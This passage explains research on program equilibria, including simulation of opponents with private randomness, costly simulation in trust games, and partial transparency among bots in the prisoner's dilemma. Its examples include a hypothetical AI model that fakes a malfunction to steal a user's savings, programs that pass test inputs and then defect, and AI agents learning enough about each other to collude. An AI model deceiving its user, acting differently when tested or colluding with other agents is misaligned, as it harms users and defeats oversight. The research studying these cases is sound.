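Like the earlier test for rare departures, the third condition ignores games in which both players depart. Mutual cooperation satisfies it when the payoff for defecting is 5, because a player who defects gains 2 and the other loses 3. Mutual cooperation does not satisfy it when the payoff is 7, because the defector then gains 4 and the other still loses 3.

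### Depths that thin out slowly

When the payoff is 6, the required probabilities fall more and more slowly with depth. An εGroundedπBot's probability of reaching each depth is a fixed fraction of its probability of reaching the previous one, so it eventually drops below what the theorem requires. A program could instead reach depth t with probability 3/(3 + 2t), which gives 1, 3/5, 3/7 and 3/9 for depths 0 to 3. If both players' programs do this, each barely deters the other at every depth. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out cooperation at a payoff of 6, although no εGroundedπBot can sustain it with private coins.

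Cooper and colleagues make the same point with a game between a government and 99 citizens. The government chooses between liberal democracy and dictatorship, and each citizen either pays taxes or evades them.

| | Nobody evades | Some evade | All 99 evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government's payoff from democracy** | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| **Government's payoff from dictatorship** | 1 | 1 | −100 |

| | Citizen pays | Citizen evades |
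|---|---|---|
| **Citizen's payoff under democracy** | 0 | 1 |
| **Citizen's payoff under dictatorship** | −0.1 | −10 |

Suppose the players want democracy with everyone paying taxes. A citizen who evades only at great depths gains 1 each time. The government can respond with dictatorship, but the citizen will usually be paying taxes then and lose only 0.1. The government must therefore detect evasion in its simulations about ten times as often as the citizen actually evades, so its program must be much more likely than the citizen's to reach great depths.

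At small depths, the citizens need the advantage. If the government chooses dictatorship nearly all the time, the citizens can make it regret this only if all 99 evade at once. Even if each citizen independently detected the dictatorship with probability 0.93, all 99 would detect it in fewer than one in a thousand games.

With geometric depths, a program that is more likely than another to reach great depths is also more likely to reach small ones, so the two requirements conflict. Cooper and colleagues give other distributions that meet both:

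| Probability of reaching at least | Government | Each citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Depth 2 | 19.8% | 1% |
| Depth 3 | 19.6% | 0.99% |

If the government always chooses dictatorship, every citizen detects it and evades, and the government gets −100. If it does so only from depth 1 onward, it gains at most 1, and only in 20% of games. But with 63% probability, at least one citizen detects this and evades, which lowers the government's payoff by 10 if it is a democracy at the time. A citizen who always evades gets about −1.2 on average, because the government detects this 20% of the time. These calculations show only that the theorem doesn't exclude the agreement. Cooper and colleagues don't construct programs that achieve it.

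### A proposal for better simulating programs

Nobody in this literature has fully described the payoffs that simulationist programs can sustain with private coins. For two players, Cooper and colleagues leave open whether such programs can achieve every agreement that meets the three conditions above. In February 2026, Oesterheld told Filan that the general case still had no full characterisation. He also said the two-player question was open, though he wasn't sure of its exact form. Duclaux and colleagues, writing later that year, don't address the question and assume throughout that the programs halt against each other.

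Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that might come closer to the limit. The first number in the random sequence determines a player's time step, and each player has their own distribution of time steps. To sample program 2 at time step 3, a simulator chooses a first number that gives time step 3 and fills in the rest from its own sequence. It gets independent samples by using different parts of that sequence. A program samples others only at time steps earlier than its own, so the simulations still end.

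The program takes several samples at each early time step and one at each later step. The hope is that deviations that start late are rare enough that the opponents can respond with whatever action is worst for the deviator. The program also has to avoid punishing players who are only punishing somebody else, so it works out what the agreed program would have done after the same simulations and checks whether the sampled action matches.

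The conjecture is that such programs can sustain any payoffs that are an equilibrium in a simpler game. In that game, each player independently draws a time step and sees a fixed number of samples of the other players' actions at each earlier step, along with what those sampled players had seen. In the theorem, players see the others' exact probabilities instead of samples. Cooper and colleagues don't prove the conjecture and leave open how much the two results differ.

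### What comparing texts does better, and worse

Programs that compare texts avoid the limit because they detect any switch at once, whatever the random numbers are. If one pirate changes programs, both of the others see the changed text and hire lawyers together, with no need for a shared coin. All the results in this table are for private coins:

| Agreement | Uncorrelated εGroundedπBots | Any simulationist programs | Text comparison |
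|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: send and be fair | Fails | Works | Works |
| Prisoner's dilemma, payoff 5 for defecting | Works | Works | Works |
| Prisoner's dilemma, payoff 6 | Fails | Not excluded | Works |
| Prisoner's dilemma, payoff 7 | Fails | Excluded | Works |
| Pirates: all cooperate | Fails | Excluded | Works |

Comparing texts is still brittle, whereas a simulationist program treats opponents the same if they behave the same. The table doesn't reflect this advantage, because an equilibrium only requires that no principal gains by switching, however much both would lose if one of them made a harmless change. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at their conference poster found it strange that they had no formal definition of robustness. Oesterheld agreed that it remains an intuitive notion, even though the search for robust programs is the main reason to accept the limits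 of simulation.

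## When the code can be checked but the coin flips cannot

A program's source code can give the probability of each action without showing which action the program will take. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg et al., 2025) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Alice plays against a robot that Bob has submitted. If the robot's own random number generator picks each action with probability 1/3, reading the code doesn't help Alice, although she would win every time if she could predict the generator. If Bob instead picks at random among three robots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, Alice can win every time by reading the submitted robot's code.

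Their 2025 model extends one from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023). In both, one player can give up some payoff to study the other before choosing an action. That player learns the other's action in the 2023 model, but only the probability of each action in the 2025 model. The table places these and the earlier models on a scale.

| What a player learns about a randomising opponent | Models |
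|---|---|
| The action the opponent will take | Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer; programs that run an opponent on a shared random sequence |
| The exact probabilities | Tennenholtz; DiGiovanni and Clifton; Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues |
| One or more sampled actions | εGroundedFairBot; uncorrelated εGroundedπBot |
| A belief about which program the opponent is | Duclaux and colleagues |

The shared sequence reveals an opponent's action only if the opponent uses no private numbers.

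Other models fall between these rows. In Eilon Solan and Leeat Yariv's games with espionage, a player pays for an unreliable signal of the opponent's action. In Matthew Young and Andrew Belmonte's oracle games, a player who pays more is more likely to learn the opponent's action. A 2023 model by Oesterheld and others reveals even less than a sample. Each program sees one number that measures how similar the two programs are, and responds with a mixed strategy.

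### Paying to learn the opponent's action

In the 2023 model, player 1 can take any action in the base game or simulate player 2, which reduces player 1's payoff by c. After simulating, player 1 knows which action player 2 will take and plays the best reply to it. Player 2 either can't tell whether player 1 has simulated or can't react to it. The paper compares this to a program game in which only one player's program can read the other's code, and doing so reduces that player's payoff.

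In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage them. If Bobble cooperates, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it equally. Bobble could also instruct the assistant to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and find out what it will do. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are:

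| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate, she walks out, because Bobble would defect if she trusted it. With simulation, one might expect Alice always to simulate and Bobble always to cooperate. But if Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then defect. In the cooperative equilibrium, both players therefore randomise:

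- Let Bobble defect with probability d. Alice expects 25 − 125d from trusting blindly and 18 − 25d from simulating. These are equal when d is 7%.
- Let Alice trust blindly with probability t and otherwise simulate. Bobble expects 25 from cooperating and 150t from defecting. These are equal when t is 1/6.

Alice's expected payoff is 16.25 and Bobble's is 25, compared with 0 each if Alice walks out. Walking out can still be an equilibrium, because if Bobble cooperates no more than 28% of the time, simulating costs Alice at least as much as she expects to gain from it.

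Alice simulates equally often at any cost c between 0 and 20. She trusts blindly with probability 1/6 because that keeps Bobble indifferent, and Bobble doesn't pay for the simulation. Bobble's probability of defecting does depend on the cost, and equals c/100. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this pattern is general. Except at a finite number of costs, a small change in c leaves the simulator's probabilities the same and changes the simulated player's probabilities linearly.

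They also define the value of information, which is how much more player 1 expects to get by knowing player 2's action than by choosing without knowing it:

value of information = average over player 2's actions b of [ max over a of u₁(a, b) ] − max over a of [ player 1's expected payoff from a ]

If player 1 sometimes but not always simulates, this value must equal c in equilibrium. When Bobble defects 7% of the time, Alice expects 0.93 × 25 = 23.25 if she knows its action in advance and 16.25 if she trusts blindly. The difference is 7, which equals the cost of simulating.

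### Who gains when the action is visible

The example is what Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer call a generalised trust game. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the base game if player 2 could publicly commit to a definite action before player 1 chose. They prove that when simulation reduces player 1's payoff only slightly, it creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in every such game with generic payoffs (payoffs without coincidental ties). They also show that such simulation makes generic games easier to solve, since a computer can find the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

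In other games, simulation may help only one player. In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, only the simulator can benefit. The paper's commitment game has the opposite effect:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 always plays L, because it gives player 2 a higher payoff whatever player 1 does. Player 1 replies with D, so player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If simulating subtracts only a small amount c from player 1's payoff, there is also an equilibrium in which player 1 simulates half the time and otherwise plays U. Player 2 then expects 2 from either action, and plays L with probability c/2 and R the rest of the time. With c = 0.1, player 1's expected payoff drops from 2 to 0.95, while player 2's rises from 1 to 2. The old equilibrium still exists, but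 unless the players stay in it, player 1 would be better off without the option to simulate.

### Paying to learn only the probabilities

A robot may use a physical source of randomness that nobody can predict. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues therefore let Alice give up some of her payoff to learn how likely Bob's robot is to take each action, but not which action it will take. She then plays a best reply to these probabilities and breaks ties in Bob's favor.

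The paper proves that every equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium when simulation reveals only the opponent's probabilities. In matching pennies, Alice would learn only that Bob's coin is fair, which she already expects in equilibrium, so she has no reason to pay for the simulation. If she could instead learn his action for less than 1, she would pay and win every time, so two fair coins would no longer be an equilibrium.

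But simulation may no longer create trust. In the 2025 paper's trust game, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000, which it turns into a profit of $40,000. The robot either splits the profit or steals her money:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice could pay 2 to learn the robot's action, there would be a cooperative equilibrium like the one with Bobble. The robot would defect 2% of the time, and the expected payoffs would be 17.6 for Alice and 20 for Bob. If she can learn only the probabilities, this equilibrium disappears:

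1. Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. He could replace it with one that defects 1% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating.
2. At a cooperation rate of 85%, Alice expects 2 from trusting, which just covers the cost of simulating.
3. Bob can go lower still, because Alice has already paid by the time she decides. She will trust any robot that cooperates at least 5/6 of the time.
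4. At exactly 5/6, trusting gives Alice an expected payoff of 0, so she loses the whole cost of simulating.

If Alice might trust or simulate, Bob has reason to use only two robots: one that cooperates 5/6 of the time and one that always defects. Above 5/6, a lower rate gives him more whenever she trusts. Below 5/6, Alice walks out if she simulates, so the rate matters only if she trusts without simulating, and then always defecting gives Bob the most. Simulating gains Alice nothing against either robot, so she never simulates, and the only possible outcome is that she walks out. The 2023 theorem guarantees a gain from simulation in generalised trust games, and this game is one, so that guarantee depends on seeing the result of the coin flips.

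It also depends on how Alice uses the information. In a program game, she can submit a program that trusts Bob's robot only if the robot is certain to cooperate. If reading the code is free, Bob's best reply is to submit such a robot, and each player gets 20. Even if reading costs 2, Alice can choose at random between this strict program and one that trusts without reading. Bob then has no reason to submit a robot that defects occasionally, because the strict program rejects it and a robot that always defects gains more when Alice trusts without reading. The players are back in the equilibrium with payoffs of 17.6 and 20, although Alice never sees the result of a coin flip. In the costly-simulation models, Alice can't commit to rejecting a robot that would be worth trusting. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that this assumption limits their results and suggest relaxing it in future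 work.

### Adjustable levels of trust

Learning the probabilities can still help if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues add the option of partial trust. Alice might secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks, where she would earn less but the robot could also steal less. Alice now chooses the column, and her payoff still comes first:

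| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Bob's robot can't tell whether Alice trusts it fully or partially, so it cooperates with the same probability q in either case. Alice expects 120q − 100 from full trust and 35q − 25 from partial trust, so full trust is at least as good for her only if q is at least 15/17, or about 88.2%. If the robot cooperated less often, an informed Alice would switch to partial trust, where Bob earns less. At q = 15/17, full trust gives Alice an expected payoff of 5.88, which leaves her something to put toward simulation.

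Suppose simulating lowers Alice's payoff by 2. In equilibrium, Bob submits the 88.2% robot with probability 92% and a robot that always defects with probability 8%. Alice simulates with probability 9/29 and otherwise trusts partially.

- Against the 88.2% robot, Alice expects 5.88 from either level of trust. Against the robot that always defects, simulating saves her the 25 she would lose through partial trust. Since 8% of 25 is 2, the savings equal the cost.
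- The 88.2% robot earns Bob 29.41 if Alice simulates and 11.76 if she doesn't. The robot that always defects earns him 0 and 25. Both robots average 17.24.

Alice's expected payoff is 3.41 and Bob's is 17.24, so both do better than if she walked out. Both would do even better if Alice could see the draw, because the equilibrium worth 17.6 and 20 exists in this game too.

The general theorem requires some form of partial trust to offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. If the robot could steal 50 under partial trust, the ratios would be equal, and partial trust would be no better for Alice than flipping a coin between full trust and walking out. Bob could then push her payoff down to 0 again. The theorem also requires Bob's payoff from cooperating under full trust to be high enough that he doesn't prefer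 to settle for partial trust.

### Robots that see what Alice does

The gain disappears if the robot can detect how much Alice trusts it. Bob can then submit a robot that always defects under partial trust and cooperates 5/6 of the time under full trust. Alice's expected payoff is −25 from partial trust and 0 from full trust, so paying to learn this only loses her money.

Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues prove that if player 2 sees player 1's action before responding, learning the probabilities never creates an equilibrium that improves on the base game for both players. The theorem assumes that player 2 doesn't choose a response if another one would be better for both. The idea of the proof is that player 2 can respond as harshly as possible to every action except one. Player 1 will then take the remaining action for no more than the payoff player 1 could guarantee anyway, which leaves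 nothing to cover the cost of simulating. The simple trust game is a special case, because the robot's choice matters only after Alice has trusted it.

### Games that also need coordination

In a pure coordination game, simulation prevents mismatches but can't improve on a successful agreement. In the earlier coordination game, matching on A gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 2 and 1, and matching on B gives them 1 and 2. If player 1 can learn player 2's probabilities by giving up 0.1 of payoff, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 submits "always play A" 90% of the time and "always play B" 10% of the time. Player 1 simulates half the time and otherwise plays A. The expected payoffs are 1.8 and 1. Both players do better than in the equilibrium where they randomise independently, which gives each 2/3, but player 1 would get 2 if they agreed on A.

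Simulation is more useful when the players need both coordination and trust. In the 2025 paper's example, which we can describe as a choice between two projects, Alice and Bob first choose a project or opt out. If they choose different projects, both get 0. Opting out pays 1 to whoever does it. If they choose the same project, they play a trust game with these payoffs:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
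|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −99, 40 |
| **Alice walks out of project A** | 9, −99 | 9, −99 |
| **Alice walks out of project B** | 10, −99 | 10, −99 |

Without simulation, both opt out and get 1. If they chose the same project, Alice would walk out because the robot would defect, and Bob would lose 99.

With simulation, Bob can choose a robot that defects just rarely enough for Alice to trust it. In project B, such a robot defects with probability 10/119, which gives Alice 10 and Bob 21.68. In project A, it defects with probability 11/119, which gives Alice 9 and Bob 21.85. So Alice prefers project B and Bob prefers project A.

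Suppose simulating costs 0.9. In equilibrium, Bob chooses project B 90% of the time and project A 10% of the time. If Alice trusts Bob and chooses project B without simulating, she gets 0 whenever he has chosen project A. Simulating would get her 9 in those cases. Because they occur 10% of the time, her average gain from simulating is 0.9, which equals the cost. She simulates with probability 129/130, which makes Bob indifferent between the projects. (The longer version of *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) gives 129/259, but Bob would then strictly prefer project B. The theorem still holds.) Alice's expected payoff is 9 and Bob's is 21.68, compared with 1 each if they opt out.

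As in the simple trust game, Bob's robot makes Alice indifferent between trusting and walking out. Here, though, she gets 9 or 10 either way, and only if she and Bob choose the same project. Simulation helps her find the right project, and the threat of losing 99 keeps Bob from submitting a robot that always defects.

This equilibrium is fragile. If Bob chose project A slightly too often, Alice would simulate every time, so Bob would always choose project A. Alice would then have no reason to simulate, and cooperation would break down. According to the paper, the partial-trust equilibrium doesn't have this weakness.

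### When seeing the draw would destroy cooperation

A player may also need to keep some random numbers secret. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues consider a game in which Bob has to store his gains in a password-protected account. Suppose he gains 20 by taking part and picks one of three passwords at random. If Alice guesses correctly, she gets 21 and he loses 21. If she guesses wrong, she loses 42. A random guess gives her an average of 1/3 × 21 − 2/3 × 42 = −21, so she doesn't guess.

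If Alice could pay 2 to learn Bob's actual choices, she would learn the password and steal the money. Bob would then be worse off than if he had never taken part, so he would opt out. If she can learn only the probabilities, she finds out that each password is equally likely, which doesn't help her.

The paper combines this account with the partial-trust game and lets Bob opt out, an outcome worse for both players than Alice walking out. If simulation is easy and reveals the draw, Bob opts out almost every time. If it is easy but reveals only the probabilities, both players still do better in some equilibrium than if Alice walked out. Hiding the draw removes the gain from simulation in the simple trust game but makes a gain possible here, so neither kind of simulation is always better for the players.

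### How hard it is to tell whether simulation helps

Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues prove that when simulation reveals only probabilities, determining whether it would improve a particular game is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The result holds whether the game's designer cares about both players, one of them, the sum of their payoffs or the lower payoff.

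The proof, sketched in the longer version, starts from a known family of games that always have an equilibrium paying both players 0. Some of these games also have an equilibrium that pays both players 1, and it is NP-hard to tell which ones do. The proof combines each game with another in which simulation always adds an equilibrium worth 1 − c to Alice and 1 to Bob. Simulation improves on the combined game only if the original game has no equilibrium that pays both players 1. Anyone who could determine whether simulation helps could therefore solve the original NP-hard problem.

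In the simulation game, Bob can choose from infinitely many robots, but Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues show that the game can be written down with a finite number. In the partial-trust game, Alice's best reply is to walk out if the robot cooperates less than 5/7 of the time, to trust partially between 5/7 and 15/17, and to trust fully above 15/17. Bob needs only the robots at the ends of these ranges, which cooperate with probability 0, 5/7, 15/17 and 1. In larger games, the number of such robots can grow exponentially with the number of Bob's actions. The paper leaves open exactly how hard it is to find an equilibrium in which Alice simulates.

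### A belief instead of the code

Duclaux and colleagues study players who may not know exactly which program they face. They ask how much AI agents must learn about each other before they can collude, and they model collusion as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

In one model of partial transparency, both principals choose from the same finite set of programs. Each program receives a belief about the opponent's program, in the form of a probability distribution over that set, and returns a definite action. A transparency map τ determines this belief, so if the opponent submits π, the program receives τ(π). The programs don't flip coins, so the only uncertainty is about which program the opponent submitted.

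The model has two extremes:

- Under full transparency, τ(π) gives probability 1 to π. Each program then knows exactly which program it faces, as in an ordinary program game.
- With no transparency, τ(π) is the same for every π. A program learns nothing about its opponent, so choosing a program is equivalent to choosing an action in the base game.

Between these extremes, the possible outcomes depend on whether a player can change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program they might submit, every belief it might receive and every action they might want, there is another program that takes that action and looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria in which nobody randomises have exactly the same outcomes as such equilibria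 of the base game.

Suppose a program can see only how its opponent behaves on a set of test inputs. If the real game uses an input outside that set, the opponent's principal can submit a program that passes every test and then defects. The tests can prevent this only if the opponent's program can't distinguish them from the real game.

### Mixing over programs in the prisoner's dilemma

Duclaux and colleagues test the model with eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Under full transparency, the game has equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with full defection, and one in which both principals choose at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. CooperateBot always cooperates, while the other two react to their opponents. The table gives the row program's payoff.

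| | Against CooperateBot | Against OBot | Against EBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **EBot** | 3 | −1 | 2 |

If the opponent's principal submits these programs with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, each of them earns 1.5 on average, and none of the other five earns more. Both programs cooperate in 11/18 of the games.

Under partial transparency, each program follows a threshold rule. It computes how it would respond to every program in its belief and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, which the paper calls the caution level. If the total is 0.6, for example, the program cooperates when α is 0.5 and defects when α is 0.7.

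The paper builds the beliefs from a measure of how different two programs are, giving higher probabilities to programs similar to the actual opponent. A behavioral measure counts the opponents against which the two programs act differently, and a syntactic measure compares the structure of their code. A signal drawn from the belief removes, on average, a fraction t of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, where t is the transparency level. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so t = 0.5 means the signal removes 1.5 bits on average.

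The table shows the lowest level of behavioral transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which each kind of cooperative equilibrium appears.

| Caution level α | Full cooperation | Mixture that cooperates 11/18 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level. To see which equilibrium a population would reach, the paper simulates populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. At or above the level in the middle column, every simulated population ends up cooperating fully. Below that level, none does, and most end in mutual defection, though in a few narrow ranges they cycle without settling.

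These thresholds depend on how the programs use their beliefs. Except at t = 0, the actual opponent is the most likely candidate under both measures, because its distance from itself is 0 and every other program in this set is at least slightly different. For any other t, a program that responded only to the most likely candidate would therefore respond to the right one, as it would under full transparency. The thresholds measure how much transparency cautious programs need if they weigh all the candidates, which is more than they would need to identify the opponent.

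Several of the programs search for proofs about their opponents, so some of the results also depend on an unresolved question about the length of certain proofs. The figures above assume one answer; under the other, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always preserves existing equilibria in other games. A program that receives better information may act differently, so an agreement that works at one level of transparency could fail at a higher one.
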